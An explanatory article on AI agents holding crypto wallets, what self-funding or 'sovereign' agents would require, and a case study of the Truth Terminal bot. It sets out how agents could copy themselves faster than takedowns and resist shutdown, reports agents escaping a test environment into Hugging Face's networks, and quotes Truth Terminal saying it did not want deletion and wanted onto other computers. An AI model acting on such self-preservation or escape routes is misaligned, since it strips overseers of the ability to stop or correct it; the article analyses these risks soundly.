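# AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets as precursors of self-funding AI

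## Blockchains, wallets, tokens and AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools. Since 2024, some people who run agents have connected them to cryptocurrency wallets, which are software for sending and receiving money over the internet without a bank. In *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong trace the practice to June 2024 and Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a Twitter account and a wallet. By October 2026, the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million transactions by AI agents on one blockchain, Base, according to Fortune.

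Running an agent costs money, and some agents now have an income, so an agent might one day be able to cover its own costs. Judging this possibility requires some knowledge of how crypto payments work and what an agent consumes.

### One payment from start to finish

A blockchain is a ledger, a record of who has paid whom. Many computers hold identical copies of it, and no bank keeps a master copy. The computers use a common procedure to agree on which new entries to add and in what order. They link each batch of entries (a block) to the one before it with a cryptographic fingerprint, so anyone can detect a later change to an old entry. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, distinguishes permissioned blockchains, where an organisation decides who may take part, from permissionless ones, which anyone with internet access can use without approval. Bitcoin and Ethereum are permissionless, and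 agents have received and spent crypto on blockchains of this kind.

*Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, gives the example of Bob paying Alice 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. To do this, Bob needs an account. His wallet software picks a random number, 64 characters long when written out, as his private key. It uses the private key to calculate a public key, and the public key to calculate a shorter string, his address, which he can show to anybody. Nobody can work back from the public key to the private key. Creating the account is free, and Bob doesn't register it with anyone.

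To pay Alice, the wallet assembles a message with her address, the amount, the most Bob will pay in fees, and the number of transactions he has already sent, which prevents anyone from submitting the same payment twice. The wallet combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. Other computers can check that the signature matches Bob's address without seeing the key. One of them passes the message on to the rest of the network, where it waits in a pool of pending transactions until a validator, a computer that assembles and checks new blocks, includes it in a block.

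Bob pays a fee for this transfer. Ethereum measures the work a transaction causes in units of "gas", and a plain transfer uses 21,000 units. At an example price of 200 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the fee is 0.0042 ETH. Bob's balance falls by 1.0042 ETH and Alice's rises by 1 ETH. The validator keeps 0.00021 ETH of the fee, and the network destroys the other 0.00399 ETH. Fees change with demand and differ a good deal between blockchains. Because the fee depends on the work and not on the amount sent, Bob would still have paid 0.0042 ETH to send 0.01 ETH, which is 42% of the payment. Agents would need a blockchain with lower fees to buy things for fractions of a cent.

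After a while the block becomes final, and altering it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. If Bob mistyped the address, he loses the money unless the recipient agrees to send it back. A bank can often recall a payment sent to the wrong person, as Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, but nobody can do this on a blockchain without controlling a majority of the network's computers. A thief who copies Bob's key can empty the account, because the network accepts any signature made with that key.

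Anyone can read the ledger, so outsiders studying agents can see exactly what an address received and paid out. But the addresses are pseudonyms, and a signature proves only that someone or something used the key, not whether a model or a person with the same key chose the payment. Marino and Juels expect that it will often be hard to tell the activity of agents from that of humans. The ledger therefore leaves open most questions about an agent's independence.

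### Who can sign

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before it opens an account. It must then check these details well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. For its financial-crime rules, the Code defines a "person" as an individual, company, partnership, trust or any other entity with legal personality, which excludes programs. A program can still use an account that a person or company has opened, and Marino and Juels list several products, from Visa and Mastercard among others, that let agents buy things on a customer's behalf.

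A program can create an Ethereum account as easily as a person can, because a few lines of code generate the key and no form or clerk is involved. *Transactions* describes the ordinary kind of account as one that a human manages, but nothing in the procedure checks for this. In *When AI agents start making payments*, Kennedy (2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, the founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, on agents: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Coinbase sells wallets for agents, so he has an interest in the claim. He is right about bank accounts under US law, but "own" is less precise, because a key gives control of a wallet, which is different from ownership. According to *Ethereum accounts*, another page of the documentation, an account is "controlled by anyone with the private keys", so an agent and its developer can both control it by holding the same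 key.

Control of an agent's wallet depends on who can produce a signature. In the most permissive arrangement, the agent's program has access to the key. If the agent has to pay for a server, the model names a recipient and an amount, and the program signs and sends the payment at once. The operator, meaning the person or company that set the agent up and can normally change or stop it, usually still administers the machine, so they can read the key and move the money. Some developers try to prevent this by creating the key inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that not even the machine's owner can read the key.

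More cautious operators keep the key themselves. The model drafts the payment, and a person must approve it before any money moves. On the ledger this looks the same as a payment the agent signed alone, which is one reason an agent's "purchases" need checking. Alternatively, a company, typically an exchange, keeps the key and makes payments when its customer asks. This arrangement, called a custodial wallet, works rather like a bank account. The company can refuse a payment, and regulators often require it to identify the customer, which is why Marino and Juels name custodial wallets among the few places where someone can exert control over crypto.

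Products now mix these arrangements. Coinbase's wallet for agents lets the agent spend without asking, up to a cap that the user sets for each session, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*. The agent is free to spend in roughly the same way as an employee with a company card.

### Smart contracts and tokens

A blockchain like Ethereum can store programs as well as balances. These programs, called smart contracts, change the ledger according to their rules. A smart contract has an address and can hold money, but it has no private key, so its code alone determines what happens to the funds. In most cases nobody, including the author, can change that code afterwards. A contract can't start itself, so somebody has to send it a transaction and pay the gas. If the gas runs out midway, the contract's changes are undone and the fee is not refunded.

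Smart contracts and AI agents are easily confused because enthusiasts describe both as autonomous. A smart contract follows fixed rules and is autonomous in the sense that it is hard to stop. An AI agent responds flexibly to whatever it finds, but the model behind it nearly always runs on an ordinary server, off the blockchain, where someone can switch it off.

Most of the assets that agents handle are tokens, which are entries in a smart contract's list of balances. When Bob sends Alice a token, he submits a transaction to the token's contract with an instruction to move a number of units from his entry to hers. The instruction appears as a long string of hexadecimal digits, so a person who approves it may have little idea what it will do. Having a human sign an agent's payments is therefore a weaker safeguard than it might seem. NIST reports that attackers increasingly trick legitimate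 signers into authorising malicious transactions, and cites the theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 as an example of the damage this can do.

Tokens differ widely because each follows the rules in its own contract. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The best known are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, which the companies back with reserves held largely in ordinary banks. A stablecoin is the obvious choice for an agent with bills in dollars, since a balance in ETH could lose a fifth of its value before the bills are due. But its holder depends on the company that issues it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Marino and Juels doubt that this control reaches very far, because stablecoins remain popular with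 money launderers.

A memecoin is a token with no claim on any business, and its price depends on attention. Launching one takes a contract and a small fee, and NIST complains that no one consistently vets new tokens before they go on sale. Much of the money around AI agents has come from memecoins. After Truth Terminal became known, its fans launched one called GOAT, whose peak value Hu and colleagues put at $1 billion. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which is usually far more than the holders could have got by selling. People call a memecoin associated with a particular agent an agent token, whether the agent, its operator or a stranger launched it.

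### The agent and its bills

A language model receives text and returns text. An agent adds a program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model its instructions, notes from earlier work and the result of the last action, and the model replies with what to do next, such as a web search or a post on social media. The program carries out the request with the appropriate tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hu and colleagues summarise this cycle as plan, reason, act and observe, and say that open-source kits make it trivial to set up.

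Payment is another tool the model can use. If the operator connects a wallet, the model can reply with an address and an amount, and the surrounding program turns that reply into a signed transfer. The program can also block the transfer, for instance because the amount exceeds a limit, so the agent's freedom depends at least as much on the program as on the model.

Memory in such a system is mostly stored text. The model does not change from one day to the next, so an agent learns from a losing trade only if a note about it appears in later calls to the model. Hu and colleagues warn that these notes decay and that outsiders can plant false ones, which is more serious when the notes guide a program that can send irreversible payments.

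Running an agent costs money, and the model is often the largest expense. Every turn of the loop makes at least one call to the model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, measured in "tokens" that are unrelated to crypto tokens. An agent that makes one call a minute makes 1,440 calls a day. If each call costs one cent, for illustration, the model costs $14.40 a day, or $432 over thirty days, and this cost rises as the agent's notes grow longer. The agent also needs a server to run the loop and storage for its memory and files. Some tools charge fees, and every crypto payment has a fee too.

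Normally the operator pays for everything with a card, through accounts in the operator's name. Hu and colleagues conclude that the operator can end the agent at any moment by stopping payment or switching it off, and that the model company can end it by banning the account or withdrawing the model. Operators can avoid relying on the model company by using an open-weight model such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. They then have to own or rent the more powerful hardware that the model needs, so they depend on a hardware supplier instead.

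An agent with money in its wallet may still be unable to pay its bills on its own. Suppose an agent receives $1,000 worth of a memecoin. It can use its key to swap the memecoin for a stablecoin on the blockchain, provided someone is willing to buy. If the server company takes only cards, somebody must then sell the stablecoin for dollars through an exchange. A person usually does this, because regulated exchanges ask customers to identify themselves. If a seller of computing accepts stablecoins directly, the agent may not need a person's help, so its independence depends heavily on how many such sellers there are and what they require of their customers.

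Companies that build wallets and payment systems for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception. In their terms, a modern agent already has a good deal of "intelligence autonomy", meaning that it acts on what it perceives and does not just follow fixed rules, but it generally lacks "execution autonomy", meaning resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It automates payments so that a human does not have to approve each one, which conventional payment systems can also do.

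This seems right about most agents today, but it doesn't remove the worry. Ari Juels, who co-edited that survey, and Marino argue that access to crypto is a step towards an agent acquiring computing power and copying itself, because crypto is easy to exchange for goods and services. The two positions are compatible. An agent that had to keep itself running would need some way to pay, and a wallet is the way that requires the least information about the payer, but many agents have both a wallet and an operator who pays all their bills. An agent funds itself only if its income covers its running costs and it can pay them from that income without a person acting for it.

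## What counts as a self-funding agent

By that standard, self-funding depends on how much money comes in and who can spend it. Researchers and companies mostly use broader words, such as "autonomous", "sovereign" and "self-sovereign", by which they often also mean that an agent is hard to shut down. But an agent can pay all its own bills even if its owner can switch it off at any moment, and a computer virus that nobody manages to eradicate is still not self-funding, because it doesn't pay its own bills.

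### The self-sovereign agent

The idea of a self-funding agent is older than today's language models. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a cloud computing service that starts as an automated business on one rented server, then uses its profits to rent more servers and install its software on them. He called such programs autonomous agents. Humans might have to build the hardware, but none would need to know that the agent existed. The simplest version could rent only from a fixed list of companies, while a better one could work out how to rent from any company, given a link to its website. Such a task was a distant prospect for software in 2014, but people now give agents tasks of roughly this kind.

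Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a fuller definition. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that obtains and allocates the resources to keep itself running, and that plans, decides and acts online "without requiring ongoing human participation in its operational lifecycle". They break this down into four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a human overseeing it in real time.
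- Resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

Only resource autonomy concerns funding. Qu and colleagues arrange the properties into four levels. At level 1, an agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can end it by stopping the program. At level 2, the agent controls funds and buys its own services, and its expected income at least covers its spending. The company that hosts it can still disable it by shutting down one server, however much money the agent has. A level 3 agent can start copies of itself on new machines and pass on its keys,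 instructions and memory. A level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and undoes the ones that fail. Qu and colleagues expect it to keep running whatever its developer later wants.

A self-funding agent is roughly a level 2 agent, but agents need not reach the levels in order. For example, an agent could copy itself without earning anything if a sponsor paid for the copies or if it ran them on computers it had broken into.

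The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. C_op is the operating cost over the same period. It consists of the cost of running the model (C_inf), outside tools and paid interfaces (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), blockchain fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry). If an agent spends $2 per attempt and succeeds once in three attempts, each paid job costs it $6, of which $4 is C_retry.

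Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by someone whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax advertises that its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens a second. A week at that price would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, and MiniMax's is a marketing claim, so they don't show that the blogging agent broke even. But an agent may need fairly little income if a cheap model can do the work.

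Whether agents can earn money reliably is less clear. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues considered the evidence weak, partly because agents build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake near the start can spoil a long job. They also pointed out that an agent can complete a job without making a profit on it, and that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and running costs together.

The condition also concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad month. It needs a reserve as well as an income. Running out may not be final. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, points out that an agent on a blockchain can only go bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it years later by topping up its wallet. This assumes that the agent's program, memory and key still exist and that some machine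 will restart it when money arrives.

For level 3, Qu and colleagues add a persistence condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent brings new working copies online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. If hosting companies remove five copies a day and the agent starts six, the population grows even if no copy lasts long.

This is weaker protection than it may seem when there are only a few copies. In the simplest mathematical model, each copy independently starts new copies at a constant rate, λ_spawn, and is removed at a constant rate, λ_takedown. The chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out is λ_takedown / λ_spawn. With a takedown rate of five and a spawn rate of six, that is 83%. Starting with ten copies reduces it to about 16%. A company that found and removed all its copies at once would do more damage than the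 model allows for.

Every copy also needs computing power. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI that escapes human control, describes this as the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to the technology, since language models, unlike most software, cost a significant amount to run. If ten copies compete for the same customers, they have ten times the costs of one copy and perhaps little more revenue. So an agent could satisfy the persistence condition for a while and go bankrupt as a result.

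### Acting, holding, earning and resisting shutdown

Much of the confusion about self-funding agents comes from treating four properties as one: acting without approval, holding money, earning money, and being impossible to stop.

Acting without approval requires no money. In the incident that prompted Hyperdimensional's essay, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. But their models kept running on OpenAI's computers, and the agents didn't copy them elsewhere or try to obtain other computing, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. Hyperdimensional describes the agents as rogue but not "truly sovereign".

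An agent can hold a large sum that it did nothing to earn. It can also earn money that is paid to someone else. For example, the blogging agent earned $200 through a publishing platform, which presumably paid into an account in its builder's name.

People usually call an agent sovereign if no one can stop it. Hu and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to perceive, decide and act towards goals without continuous human oversight, and add that a higher power may still be able to take control of an autonomous agent. They call an agent sovereign if it governs its own resources and behaviour and no higher power can override its decisions. Allen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. However, execution autonomy is only resistance to tampering and shutdown, so a program with no money could have it without meeting Hu and colleagues' requirement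 that a sovereign agent control its own resources.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, use a narrower sense, which seems more useful. They define sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence", which depends on where a program runs and hardly at all on how intelligent it is. An agent on an ordinary cloud server is not sovereign, because the cloud company can shut it down. The same agent is at least partly sovereign if it runs inside a secure enclave on a network of machines with many independent owners, because no single party can shut it down. Hu and Rong call this resistance to intervention "infrastructural hardness" and treat it as a matter of degree. For example, an agent's key might be out of everyone's reach while X can still suspend its social media account.

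Hu and colleagues are less careful on this point. Their comparison of centralised and decentralised agents gives the decentralised kind an unqualified "yes" for sovereignty, which fits poorly with their own interviews. One developer told them that most agents today would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to paid interfaces.

Allen and colleagues credit a wallet only with automating payments, but they concede that blockchains are good at treating an agent's payments like anyone else's, which makes them harder for a third party to block. Qu and colleagues put more weight on this point. They regard wallets as necessary for a self-sovereign agent because the blockchain's own rules give nobody a way to disable one. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis. A wallet makes it harder to stop an agent by closing its account, but does not affect other ways of stopping it. Even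 this protection is partial for an agent that keeps its money in stablecoins, because the issuer can freeze them.

### Six questions for any agent

Hu and Fangting describe the familiar arrangement, in which a human "principal" funds the wallet, provides the computing, sets the objective, holds the owner's keys, keeps the surplus and answers for the consequences. An agent can take over some of these roles while people keep the rest, so a single label such as "autonomous" says little about a particular case. Six questions are more informative:

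1. Who set the agent's goal?
2. Who approves its actions?
3. Who holds its keys?
4. Who pays its running costs?
5. Who can stop it?
6. Who keeps the surplus?

An agent is self-funding if its own income covers its running costs and nobody else is needed to approve or make the payments. No other conditions apply, so a self-funding agent can have an owner. A character in Hu and Fangting's fiction, for example, fully owns an agent that pays for its own model and sends him the surplus every Friday. An ownerless agent keeps running although no person or organisation controls it or is responsible for it. It need not be self-funding, since its computing might come from donors or theft.

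Even in extreme cases, a human is likely to have set a self-funding agent's goal. To keep their analysis manageable, Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective their developer specified, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and never rewrite it. This includes their level 4 agent, which no one can direct any longer. They regard agents that change their own top-level goals as a separate and poorly understood danger.

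An agent's keys include the passwords to its server, its social media account and its account with a model company, as well as the private key to its wallet. Anyone who has one of them can change what the agent does.

Who keeps an agent's surplus can affect whether anyone can stop the agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. In the second, all copies share one wallet with the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but pays the developer a tax, which is a fraction of whatever it holds above some threshold. With a threshold of $1,000 and a rate of 20%, a copy with $1,500 would pay $100. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, because developers profit from them. If they are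 right, someone will usually have a financial interest in early self-funding agents, which may make the agents easier to trace.

Outsiders can answer some of the six questions better than others. The public ledger helps them work out the costs and the surplus, but they mostly have to rely on the operator's disclosures for the goal and the approvals.

### Three hard cases

An ordinary trading bot, a smart contract that sells pictures and an agent that runs on donated money each have some features of a self-funding agent.

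| | Trading bot | Picture-selling contract | Agent living on a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Its owner | Its authors, in fixed code | Its operator |
| Who approves actions? | Nobody, within the owner's limits | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who holds the keys? | The owner, or an exchange for the owner | Nobody; it has no private key | The agent, and probably the operator |
| Who pays the costs? | The owner | People who buy pictures | The donor, in advance |
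| Who can stop it? | The owner | No single party | The operator or the hosting company |
| Who keeps the surplus? | The owner | The contract, which spends it on copies | There is none |

A trading bot buys and sells on an exchange according to its owner's rules, often making thousands of trades without anybody approving them. Hu and colleagues class algorithmic trading as a centralised application, where the software is autonomous but not sovereign, a human owner is accountable and a kill switch exists. A good bot earns far more than it costs to run, so it meets the break-even condition, but it isn't self-funding because the owner takes the profits and pays for the server. If the owner set up a standing order to pay the server bill from trading profits, the bot would fund itself, much like a vending machine whose takings pay for its electricity. Few people would find that alarming. Self-funding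 becomes worrying only in combination with other factors, above all who can stop the program.

The picture-selling contract is nearly the opposite case. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes the contract, which was built without a language model. Each contract has a "genome", a set of values that its code uses to compute a branching, coloured figure. It sells the figure as a non-fungible token (NFT), a token that stands for one particular item, to anyone who pays more than its asking price. When it has collected enough ether, it creates a copy of itself with a mutated genome. The copy looks and behaves slightly differently, and contracts with popular pictures make more copies.

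A smart contract can't start itself, so someone has to trigger the copying. Masumori and colleagues solved this with a bounty. Anyone can call the contract, and if the conditions for copying are met, it pays the caller more than the call cost in fees. The caller controls only the timing. On an Ethereum test network in 2022, the population reached 225 contracts. Ether on a test network has no market value, so the trial showed that the mechanism works but not whether anyone would buy enough pictures with real money.

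Masumori and colleagues write that they no longer control the contracts after deploying them and can only offer them services, as any third party could. This fits Hu and Rong's remark that a program following rigid rules can have very little autonomy but a great deal of sovereignty. A contract can also fund itself if its pictures sell. Unlike an AI agent, it costs nothing between calls and can wait indefinitely for a buyer, while an agent that runs continuously needs money for every hour of operation.

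The contract also makes it harder to interpret the requirement that an agent pay its costs "without a person acting for it", because people buy its pictures and trigger its copying. But they do so for their own gain, on terms fixed in the code, just as a hosting company supplies a server to whoever pays. A sensible reading of the requirement rules out a person deciding to pay the agent's bills for it, but allows people to trade with it.

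An agent funded by a gift is the kind most likely to be mistaken for a self-funding one. Suppose a donor sends $50,000 to an agent's wallet, and the agent never receives anything else. Truth Terminal received that amount in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At an illustrative $1 an hour, the agent would spend $8,760 a year, so the money would last about 5.7 years. MiniMax also quotes $0.30 an hour at half the speed, which would stretch it to 19 years. Servers and fees would shorten both periods. The agent could pay its bills from its own wallet for years and look self-sufficient while earning nothing.

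An equation from *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency that keeps a stable value in computing work, makes the difference plain:

T(t+1) = T(t) + R(t) − K(t)

A gift raises an agent's treasury once. If the agent then earns no revenue, the treasury falls by the agent's operating cost each period until nothing is left. The size of the treasury at any moment therefore doesn't show whether the agent is earning. It is also an imperfect guide to how long the agent will last, because the same balance buys more or less work as the price of computing changes.

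Qu and colleagues' condition can hide the problem because it doesn't specify the period over which revenue is compared with costs. If the gift counts as revenue, the agent takes in almost 300 times its costs in the week the gift arrives and passes, but over ten years it takes in $50,000 against costs of $87,600 and fails. The fair test is to exclude one-off gifts and any rise in the price of tokens the agent already holds, and see whether the remaining income covers the costs.

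Repeated gifts are harder to classify. Qu and colleagues' definition of resource autonomy requires only that an agent acquire funds without a fixed sponsor, so regular donations from strangers would qualify. Elsewhere they refer to revenue from activities with "measurable market value", which might exclude donations. It seems reasonable to count the tips that followers regularly send an entertaining agent, as one would for a busker, but not a large payment from one admirer.

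Investment income is another awkward case. If an agent could lend its stablecoins at 4% a year, a gift of $219,000 would earn $8,760 annually, enough to run it at $1 an hour for as long as prices and interest rates held. It would be self-funding under the definition, even though it did no work and a donor provided all its capital. With $50,000, it would need a return of 17.5% a year, which would take considerable trading skill or risk.

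## Truth Terminal

Andreessen's $50,000 went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey had built to post on X. Three months later, in October 2024, the bot's wallet held more than $1 million in memecoins, and news sites and crypto companies announced the first AI millionaire. Ayrey controlled the wallet and helped choose what the bot posted, though The Donut (2024), a newsletter, called it the first "autonomous" AI millionaire. Still, strangers did send it tokens because of what it wrote, and by January 2025 those gifts were worth far more than the bot could have cost to run.

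### Two chatbots and a coding mistake

Blake Dodge (2025) tells the early history in a profile of Ayrey for the magazine Pirate Wires. After Anthropic released its Claude Opus model in early 2024, Ayrey spent his evenings in long conversations with it about subjects such as consciousness and dissolving into the void. To get his evenings back, he set up two copies of the model to talk to each other without him. His instructions to one copy focused on themes of self-awareness. He had the other imitate a computer, which made it drop its usual helpful-assistant manner.

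Ayrey put the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In about a third of some 9,000 conversations, the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, they invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that people used to shock each other on the early web, and composed "Goatse Gospels" for it. Ayrey thought the religion was a "sticky meme", an idea likely to spread. He later wrote a paper about it and named Claude Opus as co-author.

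Ayrey then set out to make a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open-weight model, on his own conversations with Claude. He told the Collective Intelligence Project in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the data came to perhaps 500 megabytes. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the messages that had made Claude refuse, so the model learned mostly from his provocations. Dodge describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking, teenage version of Ayrey. The model wrote that it didn't want him to delete it and that it wanted to get onto other computers. A model trained on hundreds of megabytes of talk about AI and selfhood will produce sentences like these whether or not it wants anything.

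Ayrey gave the model an X account called Truth Terminal. Hu and colleagues date this to June 2024, while Dodge dates it to July. The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week.

### Andreessen's grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among the bot's first few dozen followers, and within days he was negotiating with it on X. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot's posts requested a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it lost the ability to make money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a Bitcoin address and sent $50,000 in July 2024. Ayrey confirmed the payment. The bot posted that it was fine with making money only if this fit its core goals, which it listed as fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the "goatse singularity".

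During the same negotiation, the bot described a plan to launch a token that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy, which would limit who could sabotage it later. According to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a summary of a podcast by a16z's two founders, the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, but in the International Business Times' account, the plan came first. The grant did publicise the bot and may have made a token seem more plausible to the people who later traded one.

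### How strangers made the bot rich

Truth Terminal kept posting about the Goatse Gospels through the summer, and vowed to continue until something named "Goatseus Maximus" existed. Few people outside a small circle of AI enthusiasts were paying attention. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) admits that he had followed the bot from the start and was getting bored of it.

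Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for memes, draw attention to them and promote new coins named after them. Somebody had already launched a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi. The coin didn't succeed, but Fi and Truth Terminal exchanged messages, and around this time traders began to take an interest in Truth Terminal too.

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous developer launched a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anybody can create a memecoin. An X user then invited Truth Terminal to post a Solana blockchain address so that people could send it GOAT. The bot replied with one and received about 1.93 million GOAT. It also began to endorse the token, which Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called an "apparently independent choice". The price rose, and news coverage of the rise brought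 more buyers.

Holders soon had a reason to send Truth Terminal more tokens. Boing Boing (2024) quotes an observer who said that people were donating to the account to get it to post more about GOAT. A donor can profit if the bot's posts raise the token's price. Suppose someone holds 10 million units of a new token worth a tenth of a cent each, or $10,000, and sends the bot a million of them. If one approving post triples the price, the remaining 9 million are worth $27,000. A donor who launched the token spends no dollars on the gift, and anyone can see on the ledger that Truth Terminal now holds some.

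According to Dodge, scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, sent them to its wallet and constantly posted at it. The best known was Fartcoin, which the bot's posts had inspired and which reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Some people also tried threats, and the bot once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

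The donations were therefore closer to advertising fees than to charity, but the donors paid in the tokens they wanted to advertise. This gave the bot, and whoever controlled its wallet, a stake in the price of the tokens it mentioned.

Traders also bought tokens that Ayrey himself appeared to endorse. In autumn 2024 thieves took over his X account and promoted six memecoins from it over several days. CryptoRank reports that they made more than $2.1 million and sent $750,000 of it to a casino. The Defiant reports that an online investigator known as ZachXBT linked the stolen funds to a wallet that also received money from takeovers of accounts belonging to McDonald's and the singer Usher.

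### What the millions were worth

The reported figures changed quickly. A widely shared summary, quoted by the blog amistrongeryet in October, put the wallet at about $300,000 in GOAT when the token's market capitalisation was $150 million. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the crypto wallet tracking company Arkham, gave a figure twice as high on 15 October.

| Date | GOAT | Truth Terminal's holdings | Source |
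|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 | $150 million market capitalisation | About $300,000 of GOAT | amistrongeryet |
| 15 October 2024 | More than $300 million | About $656,000, of which $635,000 in GOAT | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 a token | About $1 million of GOAT | Lazar |
| 25 October 2024 | About $0.70 a token, after a peak of $0.85 (almost $900 million) | About $1.35 million of GOAT, at 1.93 million tokens | Lazar |

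Very little of Truth Terminal's first million came from new income. Arkham and Lazar both report that it held 1.93 million GOAT tokens, and the earliest figure in the table implies about the same number, so the bot had nearly all of its GOAT from the beginning. The value of its holding rose from $300,000 to $1 million because the token's price rose. One-off gifts and price rises do not count towards self-funding, so Truth Terminal had earned next to nothing from GOAT when it became a "millionaire".

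The bot hadn't sold the tokens either. Lazar thought that by 25 October enough people were trading GOAT for the bot to cash in a good part of its tokens' value without moving the price. That is plausible, since the bot held only about 0.2% of the supply. GOAT's market capitalisation later peaked at $1.3 billion according to Dodge, slightly more than Hu and colleagues estimated.

By January 2025 the holdings were much larger and much harder to sell. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reported that the wallet contained more than 500 different memecoins with a paper value of $43 million, over $25 million of it in a single donated token, BORI. Vasileva doubted that Truth Terminal could turn most of the holdings into cash without destroying the projects behind them.

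Fartcoin was an exception, because it had many buyers. On 21 January Truth Terminal's side sold 15 million Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer. At the market price two days later, $1.45, the tokens were worth about $22 million. The buyer agreed not to resell in a way that disturbed the price, and Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Buyers normally want a discount for accepting such terms, but even a tenth of the market price would have paid for an agent that costs $1 an hour to run for more than two centuries.

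The sale makes Truth Terminal an odd case for the break-even condition. In October 2024 it had a large paper gain and hardly any revenue. Three months later, gifts from people seeking publicity had turned into real money, which could hardly be called a single donor's generosity. The bot had then met the condition on income alone.

### Who was in control

Truth Terminal did not meet the other half of the definition, because it couldn't spend the money itself. Lazar wrote that it could act only through Ayrey, whom he called "the agent's agent". People kept trying to trick the bot into sending them its tokens with cleverly worded posts, which Lazar considered pointless because Ayrey would have had to make the transfer. On 23 October 2024 Brian Armstrong offered to set up a separate wallet for the bot because Ayrey was managing the existing one, according to CryptoRank's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong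 offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto wallet*.

It is unclear how much Ayrey controlled the posts. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, reports that on 21 October he insisted that Truth Terminal wrote its posts without his intervention. He described the process more fully to the Collective Intelligence Project: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions". A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and Ayrey picked the continuations he found most novel, then had the model continue from those. Lazar adds that Ayrey filtered out racism, though not sexual content, and chose which posts the bot would reply to. Ayrey told Dodge in 2025 that he still kept it from posting some material.

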